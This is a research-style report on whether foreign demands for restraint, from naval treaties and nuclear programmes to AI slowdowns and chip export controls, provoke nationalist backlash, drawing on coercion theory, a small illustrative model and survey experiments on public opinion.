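# Do outside demands for restraint provoke nationalist resistance? Evidence from arms control, public opinion and AI

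## The question and how a backfire would be recognised

Governments often ask a rival to stop, slow or cap something it is building. They have done so over battleships, nuclear weapons and, more recently, artificial intelligence. The request may come with a threat or an offer, or it may be only a speech. An old worry is that such requests backfire because the rival government takes them as an insult, or finds it useful to treat them as one, and builds more than it would have if nobody had asked. People who share this worry tend to advise a state that wants restraint from a rival to hold back first and ask for nothing.

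Both the worry and the advice are claims about causes, which makes them hard to check. A government that loudly refuses a demand for restraint might have gone ahead with its programme anyway, or might be cutting the programme while publicly refusing. So it matters what would count as a backfire and where to look for one.

### Terms

An external demand is a call by a foreign government or other outsider for a state or its developers to stop, slow or limit a programme, with or without a threat. The United Nations Security Council made one in July 2006, when it told Iran to stop enriching uranium. The sender is whoever makes the demand. The target is the state asked to hold back, including the officials, firms and scientists who would have to comply.

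Unilateral restraint means limiting one's own programme without first obtaining the rival's agreement, as Richard Nixon did in November 1969 when he renounced biological weapons for the United States without a Soviet commitment. Reciprocal restraint means limits that each side keeps on condition that the other does too, such as those in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the battleship tonnage of Britain, the United States, Japan and two other powers. The two can be hard to tell apart when a government halts its own tests and then announces that it expects its rival to do the same, because it has both held back first and made a demand.

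Nationalist resistance is refusal that the target justifies by appealing to sovereignty, status or national honour, and not only to the programme's costs and benefits. A minister who turns inspectors away from a national shipyard is resisting on nationalist grounds if the reason is that foreigners have no business there, but not if the reason is that they would learn the thickness of the armour.

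Much of the research covers only some kinds of external demand. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011), a widely used collection of cases, includes only explicit demands by one state that another materially change the status quo, backed by a threat of military force. It excludes the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai's 1950 warning that American troops should stay south of the 38th parallel, because they had not yet entered North Korea. A demand never to build a weapon that does not yet exist would be excluded for the same reason. The definition would also exclude requests made without a military threat and appeals by private individuals.

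### Demand, denial and force

A demand asks the target to choose restraint. Denial withholds the means, whatever the target chooses. Governments usually do this through export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods or technology abroad. In this report, the controls mainly cover advanced chips and chip-making equipment. Force destroys or seizes what the target already has, as when Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

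In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling drew the basic distinction between "taking what you want and making someone give it to you". Making someone give it requires that the target know what the sender wants and have a way out. The threat of pain must therefore come with an assurance, which for weapons and technology means a promise that a target that complies will not then be punished or exploited. Brute force needs no such promise, but it can achieve only what requires no cooperation. An air force can wreck a reactor without the owner's help, but the owner then decides whether to build another, and the two sides must bargain again over that decision.

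Practitioners mix these ideas up. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction written for them, says that the basic doctrine of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff has for years used the vocabulary in ways that range from problematic to simply wrong. Part of the reason for the confusion is that the same instrument can be used either as leverage or as denial. Schelling noted that the difference lies as often in the intent as in the instrument. For example, an export control is leverage behind a demand if the sender offers to lift it once the target caps its programme, but denial if the sender means to keep it in place regardless.

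Real policies also often combine several demands. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, published an essay that argued for both a global slowdown in AI development and continued restrictions on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Chinese officials and state media attacked the essay, but their reaction alone does not show whether they were angry about the slowdown, the chip restrictions or both.

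Requests, denial and force should be considered separately because each can enlarge a programme in a different way. A state that can no longer buy foreign chips has a commercial reason to make its own, whether or not national pride is involved. A state whose reactor has been destroyed in an attack has a reason to build the next one deeper underground. Growth in either case is evidence about the effects of denial or force, but it is only weak evidence about what happens when one government merely asks another to stop.

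The same care applies to apparent successes. A state whose programme shrinks because it cannot get parts has not complied with a demand. Sechser records compliance separately from what he calls compulsion. In his example, Iraq in 1990, Saddam Hussein rejected the American demand to leave Kuwait, and the United States and its allies then drove his army out, so the demand failed even though the army left.

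### Four outcomes

A hypothetical missile programme has a budget of 100 this year. Its government was going to raise it to 110 next year, whatever anyone abroad said. A rival now demands a freeze at 100.

| Growth after the demand | New budget | Difference the demand made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | −10 | Compliance |
| 4% | 104 | −6 | Partial compliance |
| 10% | 110 | 0 | Defiance |
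| 18% | 118 | +8 | Backfire |

A target complies when it does what the sender asked, and partially complies when it does only part of it. It defies the demand when it refuses and carries on as it would have done anyway. A demand backfires when it makes the programme, or support for it, larger than it would otherwise have been.

In the last three rows the budget went up after a foreign government said it should not, so a newspaper could fairly report three refusals. Yet at 4% the sender got more than half of what it wanted, and at 10% the demand made no difference on this measure. Only at 18% would the sender have done better to keep quiet. A list of rejected demands, however long, therefore shows at most that demands are useless. Showing that they do harm requires cases like the 18% one. The difference matters in practice because a useless demand may still be worth trying if it takes little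 effort, but a harmful one is not.

Researchers do not use these words consistently. *Backlash*, Terman's dissertation on international criticism of human rights abuses, uses "defiance" for an increase in the criticised behaviour, which is a backfire in the terms above. *Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, 2019) uses "provocation" for an earlier step, in which a threat or attack that should reduce a target's resolve, meaning its determination to resist, increases it instead. Provocation need not end in a backfire, because a government can become more determined and still have no money for more missiles.

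Datasets can also obscure the distinction. Sechser codes responses as full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance, which is enough for his purpose of finding out when threats succeed. But a target that doubled its programme out of spite would be coded the same way as one that ignored the threat.

### The missing baseline

The table can separate backfire from compliance because it assumes the budget would have risen by 10% without the demand. In real cases nobody observes that figure, yet the verdict depends on it. If the budget had been going to rise by only 2%, the 4% rise in the table would be a small backfire rather than partial compliance. If it had been going to rise by 25%, the 18% rise would be partial compliance rather than a backfire.

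Provocation is the obvious explanation for why Americans were far more willing to fight Japan after Pearl Harbor than before it, but Dafoe and colleagues list several others. The public may have come to see more at stake in the world conflict over those months anyway, or Americans may have been willing all along to fight for the status quo but had not needed to until someone challenged it openly. In either case, the attack did not raise resolve. It may also have raised resolve for reasons other than wounded honour, by revealing how expansionist or how powerful Japan was, or by making people want a return on the losses they had already suffered.

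Each of these has a counterpart when the sender uses words instead of bombs. A government tends to complain about a shipyard once it sees construction begin, so some of the growth that follows the complaint was already under contract. Criticism also falls most heavily on rivals, and it is least likely to work on them, as Terman wrote in Public Seminar. A rival's eagerness to stop a weapon may also suggest that the weapon is perhaps worth more than its owner had thought, so even an owner who feels no anger might order more.

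This last case would be a real backfire without any nationalism. Nationalist resistance can also occur without a backfire, at least in principle, if a government refuses a demand in the name of national honour and then builds exactly what it had planned. The claim that outside demands provoke nationalist resistance, and that this makes matters worse, is therefore true only if the demand enlarged the programme and honour or sovereignty was a good part of the reason.

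Without a baseline, demands can also look more effective than they were. Iran's revolutionary government rejected American demands to release the embassy hostages in 1979 but released them in 1981. Sechser points out that the American threat of force had dissipated by then, so he does not count the release as a success for the threat.

Judging the advice to hold back first requires a further comparison, between a demand and unilateral restraint. Suppose that restraint by the sender would have brought the invented programme's growth down to 6%. A demand that left growth at 10% did no harm compared with silence, but growth was four points higher than it would have been under restraint. To defend unilateral restraint, someone need only show that it would have done better than the demand in the same case, whether or not the demand backfired, but that outcome can't be observed either.

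### Where resistance shows

Resistance can show in official statements, public opinion, and the programme's budget and output. Statements are by far the easiest to collect but probably the least reliable sign of a backfire.

One reason is that tough talk wins approval at home even when no action follows. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* reports two survey experiments in China about territorial and maritime disputes. Citizens disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened to use force, but they approved of vague threats even when no tough action followed. They also approved more when the government justified current restraint by pointing to future success. Weapons programmes are a different subject, but the incentive seems to apply to them too, so a government that has decided to give way has good reason to sound furious.

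Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, argues that vivid public anger draws foreign attention to a state's threats, while the state's visible management of that anger signals that the threats are conditional. On this account, public anger is partly a means of bargaining with foreign governments.

Polls measure what people think more directly. If a foreign demand raises support for a programme, that is a backfire in support by the definition above, even if the budget never changes. How much it matters depends on whether the people who set the budget care about the polls.

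The sender wants to change budget and output, which are often secret. Iran is the standard example of how this secrecy can mislead observers. In November 2007 US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, and they attributed the halt primarily to international pressure. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton 2013) describes how they reached this judgement. In public, Iran had agreed with France, Germany and Britain in October 2003 to suspend enrichment, and for about two years it observed stricter inspection rules. It stopped observing them in October 2005 and announced that it was resuming enrichment, and the Security Council imposed sanctions in December 2006. As late as June 2007 the agencies' draft repeated their 2005 view that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons, but new intelligence collected that year changed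 it. If the final judgement was right, the agencies had failed to recognise the halt for more than three years.

Even then, the verdict depended on the definition of "programme". In a footnote, the analysts limited the term to weapon design, weaponisation and covert conversion and enrichment work, and excluded the declared civil enrichment that most worried the White House. One also cannot credit the halt to a demand alone, because the pressure in 2003 included the exposure of hidden sites and a deadline from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and European governments were negotiating with Tehran at the same time.

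### Who resists

Several groups within a target country can resist a demand for different reasons, so a statement such as "Iran refused" is shorthand. Leaders may see the demand as a threat to their own power and stir up opposition to it, while ordinary citizens with nothing personally at stake may feel that outsiders are attacking their country. Inside Story distinguishes these two reactions in discussing human rights criticism. Terman argues that some regimes even provoke foreign shaming deliberately because the dispute helps them at home.

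The armed services and the scientists have careers and budgets that depend on the programme. *Why do states build nuclear weapons?* argues that security is only part of the reason, because weapons programmes also serve more parochial interests. An admiral need not feel insulted to object to a treaty that would cut his fleet, though national honour may be his most presentable argument. Firms, which have customers and investors to consider, may lobby against a limit or quietly welcome one that also binds their competitors.

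The same demand can affect each of them very differently. Schelling made this point about the bombing of London in 1940, which terrified the people under the bombs but which Churchill's government experienced as disrupted transport and workers arriving late. Similarly, a threat to a firm's export sales may ruin the firm but be a nuisance to the ministry that decides whether the programme continues.

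## Why a demand might harden or soften its target

If the consequences of refusing a demand get worse, the target should become less willing to refuse. Dafoe and colleagues call this assumption cost sensitivity, and theories of coercion generally rest on it. An argument that demands harden their targets therefore has to identify something else that the demand changes and explain how it could outweigh the worse consequences. There are at least six candidates. They can operate together, but a sender would need a different way to avoid each one.

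### Honour and reputation

Dafoe and colleagues argue that a threat can harden a government's resolve by giving it more to lose from yielding. The government may see the threat as a test of whether outsiders can push it around. If it yields, the sender and other observers may conclude that pressure works and apply more of it later. The threat therefore increases the harm from yielding as well as from refusing, and the government becomes more determined if the harm from yielding increases more. In the extreme case, it could be rational to risk a devastating war over something of little material value.

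This reasoning is strongest when a state expects many later disputes over large stakes, when other states treat those disputes as connected, and when observers can clearly tell that the state backed down. Weapons programmes often do not meet the last condition. A navy that cancels two ships after a foreign protest can say it ran short of money, and outsiders will struggle to prove otherwise.

Concern for honour can also provoke resistance, even when people don't expect yielding to invite future challenges. People who feel they have a right to respect may think they must resist an insult whatever the consequences. *Tying The Adversary's Hands* (Cho 2018) traces provocation to individuals' anger and concern for honour. Dafoe and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet separate honour from reputation, because a leader may lose his temper on purpose. They cite a friend and biographer of Andrew Jackson,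 who said the president knew "when to get into a passion and when not". Honour and reputation are a little easier to distinguish when a demand is secret. Third countries cannot think less of a state for yielding to a demand they never heard about, but the ministers who read it may still feel insulted.

Dafoe and colleagues reviewed historical incidents and concluded that an act provokes more if it is deadly, disrespectful, explicit, public and deliberate, and if no apology follows. Most of their examples involve attacks or dangerous manoeuvres by ships and aircraft. A request to cap a shipyard's output kills nobody and may carry no threat, so it should provoke a weaker reaction.

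They do count bare demands as provocations, though. In the XYZ affair of 1797–98, French agents demanded bribes from American diplomats. Americans were furious when they found out, and many backed a stronger military under the slogan "Millions for defense but not one cent for tribute". This is closer to a backfire than a refusal would be. But France was demanding money, not restraint, and French privateers were already seizing American merchant ships, which was reason enough to want a navy.

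### Reactance and reactive devaluation

In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm described reactance, which occurs when someone tries to take away a freedom that people believe they have. They want the freedom back, the forbidden option starts to look more attractive, and the most direct way to recover the freedom is to do what they were told not to do. The reaction is stronger when the freedom matters more or the pressure is greater. It can occur without an audience or a rival, so in principle a friendly government could provoke it by using the word "must".

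Brehm's theory is about individuals, so applying it to a cabinet or a defence ministry requires further argument. The theory also covers only freedoms that people think they already have. A state that has signed away the right to build a weapon, or never thought of building it, is therefore less likely to see a demand for restraint as a loss of freedom than one with a half-finished prototype.

When a demand comes with an offer, the target may value the offer less because an adversary made it. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger called this tendency reactive devaluation. Suppose a rival proposes that both sides freeze their missile forces at current levels. The target's officials ask why the rival wants this, conclude that current levels must favour the rival, and value the proposal less. The American congressman Floyd Spence reasoned this way about the SALT talks on limiting nuclear weapons.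 He said that the Russians would accept only a treaty in their own interest, and that such a treaty could not be in America's.

Malhotra and Ginges (2010), in *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements*, point out that marking down a proposal because an enemy favors it need not be irrational. If officials are unsure what the proposal is worth, the enemy's enthusiasm is evidence of its value to them. Marking it down becomes a bias when the value of the terms is already clear, or when officials assume that any gain for the rival must be a loss for themselves.

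The discount can also depend on domestic politics. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) found in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* that Jewish hawks devalued even a proposal attributed to their own, dovish government. A sender may therefore gain little by having a neutral country present its plan if the target's hawks come to associate the plan with their domestic opponents.

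### Status and the next demand

Unequal terms also rank the two sides. A government offered three ships to its rival's five may accept that three are enough to defend its coast but still object to signing a public document that ranks it below its rival. Raising the numbers to six and ten would give it more ships without removing that objection.

Bland and Ross (2008), in *Relational Barriers*, drew a related lesson from working with the parties in Northern Ireland and in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The weaker side tends to feel humiliated by its circumstances and by its inability to change them, and it resists any agreement that would prolong the humiliation. They add that it may also respond coolly to unilateral concessions from the stronger side, even ones that would leave it better off. This complicates the advice that a strong state should hold back first, because the gesture may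 remind the weaker state of the imbalance between them. However, these are practitioners' reflections on communal conflicts, and governments bargaining over missiles may be less sensitive to humiliation.

A target may also refuse a demand because it expects one concession to lead to another. Before the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson argued that accepting one reduction of American rights would bring many further humiliations. Trager's *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* supports this worry with a formal model in which a state that offers a compromise leads its adversary to believe that it would concede still more. But states in the model still offer compromises, so the fear does not by itself rule out a deal.

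Sechser argues that the target refuses in order to look tough and deter later demands. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, think the target may have a simpler reason to refuse. If it believes the sender will make intolerable demands later whether or not it gives way now, it gains nothing by giving way and may as well keep what it has for as long as it can.

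### Leaders who can use the pressure

Some leaders benefit from a foreign demand for restraint because they can use it against domestic opponents. For example, a president who wants a larger missile budget could publicise the demand, say that foreigners are trying to keep the country weak, and ask why his opponents in parliament agree with them. Some opponents might then stop objecting to avoid looking disloyal, and the budget could pass even if the demand had insulted nobody in the government.

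Leaders who wanted an incident have sometimes staged one. Dafoe and colleagues recount how the Swedish king faked a Russian attack on the town of Puumala in 1788, after which his parliament agreed to war.

Leaders can also publicize a private request, so a sender cannot ensure that it stays private. In July 1870 the French ambassador asked the Prussian king to promise that no prince of his family would ever again be a candidate for the Spanish throne. Bismarck published a report of the conversation, edited to make the exchange look insulting, and France declared war. The report provoked France, which had sent the request, but a target's government could use the same tactic to provoke its own public.

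### What might soften a target

A demand can give its target information as well as make refusal less attractive. The sender's engineers may know that a reactor design is unstable or that a warhead could go off by accident, which would make the programme less valuable to the target too. The target has reason to suspect exaggeration, so a warning will probably be more persuasive if the target's own scientists can check it, and less so if officials hear only that a rival is anxious for them to stop.

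Demands can also help people in the target country who already favoured restraint. Bland and Ross observe that militants who turned to politics often did so without a great change in their beliefs. Their calculation had shifted from 51 to 49 in favour of violence to 51 to 49 against it. A finance minister who has argued for years that a missile programme costs too much may win the argument once a foreign loan depends on it, but his opponents may also start calling him a foreign mouthpiece. He is probably better placed if the demand comes with something he can present as a gain, such as the loan or a limit on the rival's missiles.

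Reciprocal limits give the target a direct reason to comply, because they also reduce the threat it faces from the other side. Malhotra and Ginges argue that people may even want the other side to like the deal, since a side that feels cheated is unlikely to carry it out. In their telephone survey of Israelis, hearing that most Palestinians supported a peace plan did not make respondents less willing to vote for it. This suggests that a rival's approval does not always put people off a deal.

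Governments usually cannot make all their concessions at once. As Bland and Ross note, one side has to go first without knowing whether the other will follow. One way to reduce the risk is to divide the exchange into steps small enough that a betrayal would do little damage, an idea behind Charles Osgood's scheme of graduated concessions.

### A worked illustration

A small invented model shows how these considerations combine. A target can comply, which means giving up its programme, or refuse and carry on. If it complies, it gains M, the value to it of the sender's restraint in return, and pays H, the honour cost of yielding. If it refuses, it keeps the programme's value, V, but faces a chance p of a punishment that would cost it C. Complying is therefore worth M − H and refusing is worth V − pC. The target complies if the former is larger, which rearranges to

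M + pC > V + H

In the table the programme is worth 10, and the target faces a 50% chance of losing 10 as punishment, so pC is 5. The honour cost is 3 for a public demand and 0.5 for a private one. The private figure is above zero because the sender will know that the target gave way even if nobody else does.

| Demand | M + pC | V + H | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, M = 6 | 6 + 5 = 11 | 10 + 0.5 = 10.5 | Complies |
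| Public, M = 6 | 6 + 5 = 11 | 10 + 3 = 13 | Refuses |
| Public, M = 9 | 9 + 5 = 14 | 10 + 3 = 13 | Complies |
| Private, M = 0 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 10 + 0.5 = 10.5 | Refuses |

With the original offer of 6, making the demand public is enough to make it fail. But a sender that has to ask in public can make up for this by offering more, and a polite request fails if the sender offers nothing and threatens too little. The numbers are arbitrary, and the private demand would also have failed with a weaker threat or a more valuable programme.

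Most of the other mechanisms change one of the terms in the inequality. Reactive devaluation lowers M, because the target discounts what a rival offers. Reactance raises V, because the programme becomes more attractive to the target once someone has forbidden it. A credible warning that the technology is dangerous to its owner lowers V.

The inequality also shows a problem with unilateral restraint. If the sender restrains itself whatever the target does, the target receives M whether or not it complies, so M is no longer a reason to comply. Unilateral restraint might still work by lowering V, if the target mainly wanted its missiles to match the sender's. The target might also comply because it expects the sender to resume building otherwise, but then the restraint is conditional, even if nobody has said so.

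### Why a threat needs an assurance

In the model so far, a target that complies is safe. Schelling thought every threat needs to come with that assurance. Suppose instead that the target doubts it would be safe if it complied.

Let r be the chance that the sender punishes the target even after it complies. Complying is then worth M − H − rC, and the condition for compliance becomes

M + (p − r)C > V + H

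Only the difference between p and r now matters. If the target expects the same chance of punishment either way, p − r is zero and C drops out of the calculation, so threatening more damage would make the target no more inclined to comply. Even a small chance of being punished despite complying can make a demand fail. The private demand in the table succeeded by a margin of only 0.5, so a one-in-twenty chance would have been enough. If the target also doubts that the sender will keep its side of the bargain, it should count only part of M.

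Cebul and colleagues argue that power raises both p and r. A stronger sender is more likely to carry out its threat, but also more likely to make another demand after the target complies. If growing strength raised p from 0.5 to 0.8 and r from 0 to 0.4, the difference between them would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, and the sender's demand would become less effective. They leave open whether power increases or reduces compliance overall. They think a strong state's best remedy is a reputation for restraint, which it earns by keeping its bargains and not asking more of those who comply. This reputation should make its assurances more believable without making its threats less so.

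Iraq before the 2003 invasion is one of their examples. The United States demanded that Saddam Hussein give up forbidden weapons but would not promise that he could stay in power if he did. During earlier weapons inspections, Tariq Aziz, a senior Iraqi minister, had complained that Iraq could keep complying further and still have no guarantee against attack. The example is imperfect because Saddam may have doubted the threat as well as the assurance. There is some evidence that he expected other powers to limit any American attack.

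Assurances are harder to give for some demands than for others. Schelling observed that a sender who wants its opponent to move back a mile must also convince the opponent that it won't then demand a second mile. A sender who only wants the opponent to stay put can show good faith by staying put itself. Dismantling missiles is like moving back, while not building the next one is closer to staying put, although a government with a production line already running may not see it that way.

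### When provocation makes a threat believable

Senders have reasons to speak publicly even though giving in to a public demand can damage the target's honour. A leader who makes a threat in front of his own voters may lose their support if he doesn't carry it out, so the target has more reason to believe him.

*Provocation, Bargaining, and War* (Cho, Haynes and Yoder, 2024) uses a formal model to show that a challenger can sometimes get a better offer by provoking its target than by staying quiet. In the model, the challenger can signal its resolve by an act, such as a mobilisation, that also makes the target more determined. A bluffer does not want to face an angrier opponent, so a challenger that sends the signal anyway is more likely to be serious. Learning this can partly offset the target's anger and, in some conditions, lead it to make a more generous offer.

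The same result can occur with the invented numbers above. The public demand with M at 6 failed because 11 is less than 13. But if the sender's willingness to speak publicly convinces the target that the chance of punishment is 80% rather than 50%, pC rises to 8, the left side becomes 14, and the target complies despite the higher honour cost. Any chance above 70% would have been enough.

So a threat can provoke the target without making the outcome worse for the sender. This argument applies only to senders that can punish the target and whose threats the target had doubted. Cho and colleagues illustrate it with the Agadir crisis of 1911, in which Germany sent a gunboat to a Moroccan port and then settled with France that November. Their result concerns the offers that states make in a crisis and whether they go to war. It does not follow that the target will build fewer weapons afterwards,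 since a government can make a generous offer one year and order more ships the next.

### From defiance to backfire

In the illustration, a target that refuses gets V − pC, which doesn't include the loss of honour, H, because only a target that yields suffers it. Raising H from 3 to 300 would make refusal certain but would not add any missiles to the programme. Honour in this form can therefore explain defiance, but explaining a backfire requires a further step.

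A demand for restraint can change what a government builds only by changing how much it wants to build or how easily it can. Suppose the government had rejected an extra missile battery because it would cost 4 units and was worth only 3. The demand backfires if it raises the battery's worth above 4 or lowers its cost below 3.

A demand could harden its target by convincing it that the sender is hostile. According to Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, states that come to believe another state is hostile often build arms, look for new allies or even strike first. In his model, diplomatic statements can change what states believe about each other's intentions even when the sender gives up nothing by making them. A request to give up missiles, for example, might suggest to the target that the sender is planning for a war in which those missiles would get in the way. The target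 would then value additional missiles more, even if it did not find the request insulting.

Honour can have the same effect if the government builds more to answer the insult, and so values the battery partly as a gesture. A leader who uses the demand to silence critics also makes the battery politically easier to build, even if its price stays the same.

A request could therefore backfire by revealing hostility even if it is polite and private, and a loud, insulting one might lead only to a refusal. Advice to senders about tone and privacy mainly addresses the target's loss of honour. It would not help much if the target has correctly concluded from the request that the sender is preparing to fight it.

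### What one should expect to observe

These explanations differ on which demands will go badly. If reactive devaluation matters, a target should respond better to a proposal from a neutral country than to the same proposal from a rival. If reactance matters, the sender's identity should be less important and the wording of the demand more important. If the main obstacle is fear of later demands, a state that has kept earlier bargains should do better than an equally strong one that has broken them.

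If targets resist mainly to protect their honour and reputation, private demands should succeed more often than public ones on the same terms, whereas privacy should make little difference if they resist mainly because a demand reveals hostility. In Cho and colleagues' model, public pressure can do better than silence when the target had thought the sender was bluffing.

Public and private demands are hard to compare using the historical record. Dafoe and colleagues note that governments often make coercive demands privately first. Some of those demands presumably work, and both sides then have reason to keep quiet about them. Governments may go public with the ones that fail. Public demands would then be aimed disproportionately at stubborn targets, which would make publicity look more harmful than it is.

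A target should resist a demand for equal limits less than a demand for unequal ones, even if the unequal limits would leave it with more weapons. It should also be more willing to accept a demand that offers something in return, provided it believes the sender will deliver and will not then demand more. If the sender's own restraint works because it is conditional, the target should cooperate less when it thinks the sender will continue that restraint regardless of what the target does.

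If a demand for restraint backfires, there should be evidence in the programme it targets. The best evidence would be a project that planners rejected before the demand and approved soon after, with records showing that the demand changed their minds.

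## Survey experiments on threats, sanctions and foreign criticism

Survey experiments can provide the baseline that history lacks, at least for the opinions of ordinary people. Researchers randomly assign respondents to groups and give each group a different story. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a difference in their answers should come from the stories. The group with the plainest story serves as the baseline.

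None of the experiments below quite tests whether a demand for restraint backfires. In a direct test, two groups would read about the same national programme, but only one would read that a foreign government had asked their country to cap it. Both would then say how much they supported the programme. In most of the experiments below, everyone reads about the same dispute and the researchers vary something else, such as a death, a tariff or a foreign leader's tone. They therefore test the effects of force, denial and assurance better than the effect of a request alone.

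### A death over the East China Sea

Dafoe and colleagues tested for provocation in February 2016 on 1,761 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. All participants read that the United States claimed a right to conduct military operations in the East China Sea and that China wanted to restrict American access. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of five groups.

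The control group read nothing more. A second group read that China had deliberately shot down an American plane it accused of trespassing, killing the pilot. Two more groups read about a Chinese plane that made several close passes at an American one. In one version the planes nearly collided, and in the other they collided and the American pilot died. The last group read that an American pilot had died when his plane crashed in a storm on a routine patrol.

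Respondents then said how far the United States should go to assert its claims. The attack raised their resolve on all four measures.

| Willing to accept, to assert the American claim | Control | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Use of military force | 40% | 64% |
| At least a low risk of war | 42% | 58% |
| Some economic cost | 57% | 66% |
| Some military deaths | 27% | 38% |

The attack group expected about ten more American deaths in future than the control group did, but more of them were willing to accept deaths. If people simply became less willing to fight as they expected more deaths, that willingness should have fallen. Few took an extreme position, though, and the share who would accept any risk of war, however high, rose only from 3% to 6%.

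An attack could harden people's attitudes by revealing that China is more aggressive than they had thought, and the attack group did rate China's intentions as more aggressive. The two stories about close passes address this problem because the Chinese pilot behaves the same way in both, and only luck determines whether the planes touch. The death should therefore reveal nothing new about China. Dafoe and colleagues call this a hypothetical natural experiment. Respondents' ratings of Chinese intentions and military strength hardly differed between the two versions, but 58% supported using force after the collision, compared with 46% after the near miss. With about 365 people in each group, the margin of error on that 12-point difference is roughly seven points either way. Tolerance for economic costs also rose, from 58% to 66%. Tolerance for deaths and for the risk of war rose by amounts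 that chance could explain.

The researchers concede that the two versions may not be perfectly matched, since readers could conclude that a pilot who hit another plane was flying more recklessly than one who missed.

The storm story served as a placebo and had no detectable effect on any of the four measures. People are often reluctant to abandon something they have already made sacrifices for, but if any death in a cause were enough to make them want to see it through, the storm should have raised resolve too. With about 340 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a small effect, but probably not one as large as the attack's.

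Respondents also rated how much different considerations mattered to them, and rated avoiding a conflict that would cost lives highest. The attack and the collision made people care more about punishing China and honouring the dead pilot, and less about the risk of war. The effect on concern for America's reputation was weaker. This suggests that anger and honour mattered more than calculations about future challengers, although people don't always know their own motives.

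The experiment's main weakness as evidence on restraint is that every group, including the control group, read about the Chinese demand. It therefore measures the effect of adding a death to the demand, but not the effect of the demand itself. The group that read about a near miss comes closest to a test of pressure without bloodshed. Support for force was six points higher in that group than in the control group, but with groups of this size the difference could be due to chance.

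Mechanical Turk workers are also not a random sample of Americans, but the researchers had found similar results in several pilot studies, including one in China.

### The sender's record and tone

In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues tested their argument about assurances on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. In their scenario, set in 2025, China demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China promises peaceful relations if the United States agrees and threatens "active measures" if it refuses. Respondents took the role of policy advisers and chose from options ranging from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs.

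The researchers randomly varied two facts in what respondents read. One was whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region. The other was whether China had kept to a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide a different group of islands, or had pressed Vietnam for more afterward.

Respondents who read that China had kept its word were about 13% less willing to resist. They trusted its promise to leave American forces alone if the United States gave way more than other respondents did, and they found its threat no less believable. In the model from the previous section, r is lower and p is unchanged.

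Chinese military superiority made the threat more believable by around 0.4 on a five-point scale and the promise less believable by about half as much. Overall, it made respondents less willing to resist, which is evidence against the idea that pressure generally hardens people. This result may not hold for every strong sender, however. The typical respondent thought China only as likely as not to act on its threat, which left plenty of room for power to make the threat more convincing. If everyone already believed a sender's threat, more power would add little to its credibility but could still make the sender's promise less believable.

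The islands in the story belonged to an ally of the respondents' country, and people may find it easier to concede an ally's islands than their own country's weapons. All respondents also read the same demand, so the experiment compares more and less trustworthy senders but doesn't show whether making no demand would have worked better for either.

In *A Preference for War*, Gottfried and Trager varied the sender's tone. In the summer of 2012 they asked 2,500 American adults about a dispute with Russia over a resource-rich part of the Arctic. In one version, the Russian leader says that if Russia's rights are not respected at the negotiating table, they will be on the battlefield. In the other, he calls for negotiations involving the international community. Respondents then read that the dispute had ended either in one of eleven peaceful divisions of the territory, in steps of ten percentage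 points, or in a war that America won or lost. Finally, they said whether they approved of how the president had handled the dispute.

After the belligerent statement, respondents approved less of a president who settled for under half the territory, and their approval of one who fought and won was 18 percentage points higher. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of a demand's tone, because it changes the tone while keeping the terms the same.

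Approval also depended heavily on the terms, and respondents preferred an even split to a larger American share. Averaged over both tones, 29% approved when the United States got none of the territory, 80% when it got half and 66% when it got everything. Among Democrats, approval fell from 91% at an even split to an average of 73% for larger American shares. The drop among Republicans was small enough to be due to chance.

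If people elsewhere react similarly, a leader would find it much easier to defend equal limits at home than unequal ones. But in the Arctic story, neither side had a better claim by design, so half was the obvious fair share. If one state has a thousand missiles and the other has fifty, equal totals, equal cuts and equal percentage cuts lead to different outcomes, and each side can call a different one fair.

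The researchers also split their respondents among 26 versions of the story, with fewer than a hundred people in each group. The broad pattern is clear, but the approval figure for any single version is a rough estimate.

### Provocation and losses in Chinese opinion

The experiments described so far asked Americans how they would react to foreign pressure. For *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) ran two survey experiments in China and studied Chinese reactions to real US naval patrols in the South China Sea. People disapproved more of their government for failing to respond toughly when an incident seemed provocative.

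According to the researchers, a leader who invokes a foreign provocation to win support also raises the standard by which the public judges him, even if the provocation is exaggerated or long past. A government that denounces a demand for restraint may therefore find it harder to accept part of that demand later. It may avoid this by keeping its threats vague, since the Chinese experiments on crisis rhetoric described in the first section suggest that the public will accept vague threats.

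This research looked at military incidents and measured approval of the government's response. It did not directly measure support for a buildup of any kind.

Economic pressure gives people reasons both to be angry and to want a settlement. Yue's Yale dissertation, *Harnessing the Masses* (2021), examined the balance between the two during the US–China trade war. Yue surveyed more than 3,000 Chinese citizens in two waves, in August 2018 and January 2019. Respondents read about different hypothetical outcomes of the dispute and said how much they approved of their government.

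Respondents approved of standing firm partly because they thought it good for China's reputation for resolve, but approved less when they considered the economic losses. In August the losses influenced approval at most a fifth as much as reputation did. By January, after the trade war had fully escalated, they had about half as much influence as reputation. Among doves, whom Yue defines as people with a more favourable view of the United States, losses and reputation had about equal influence.

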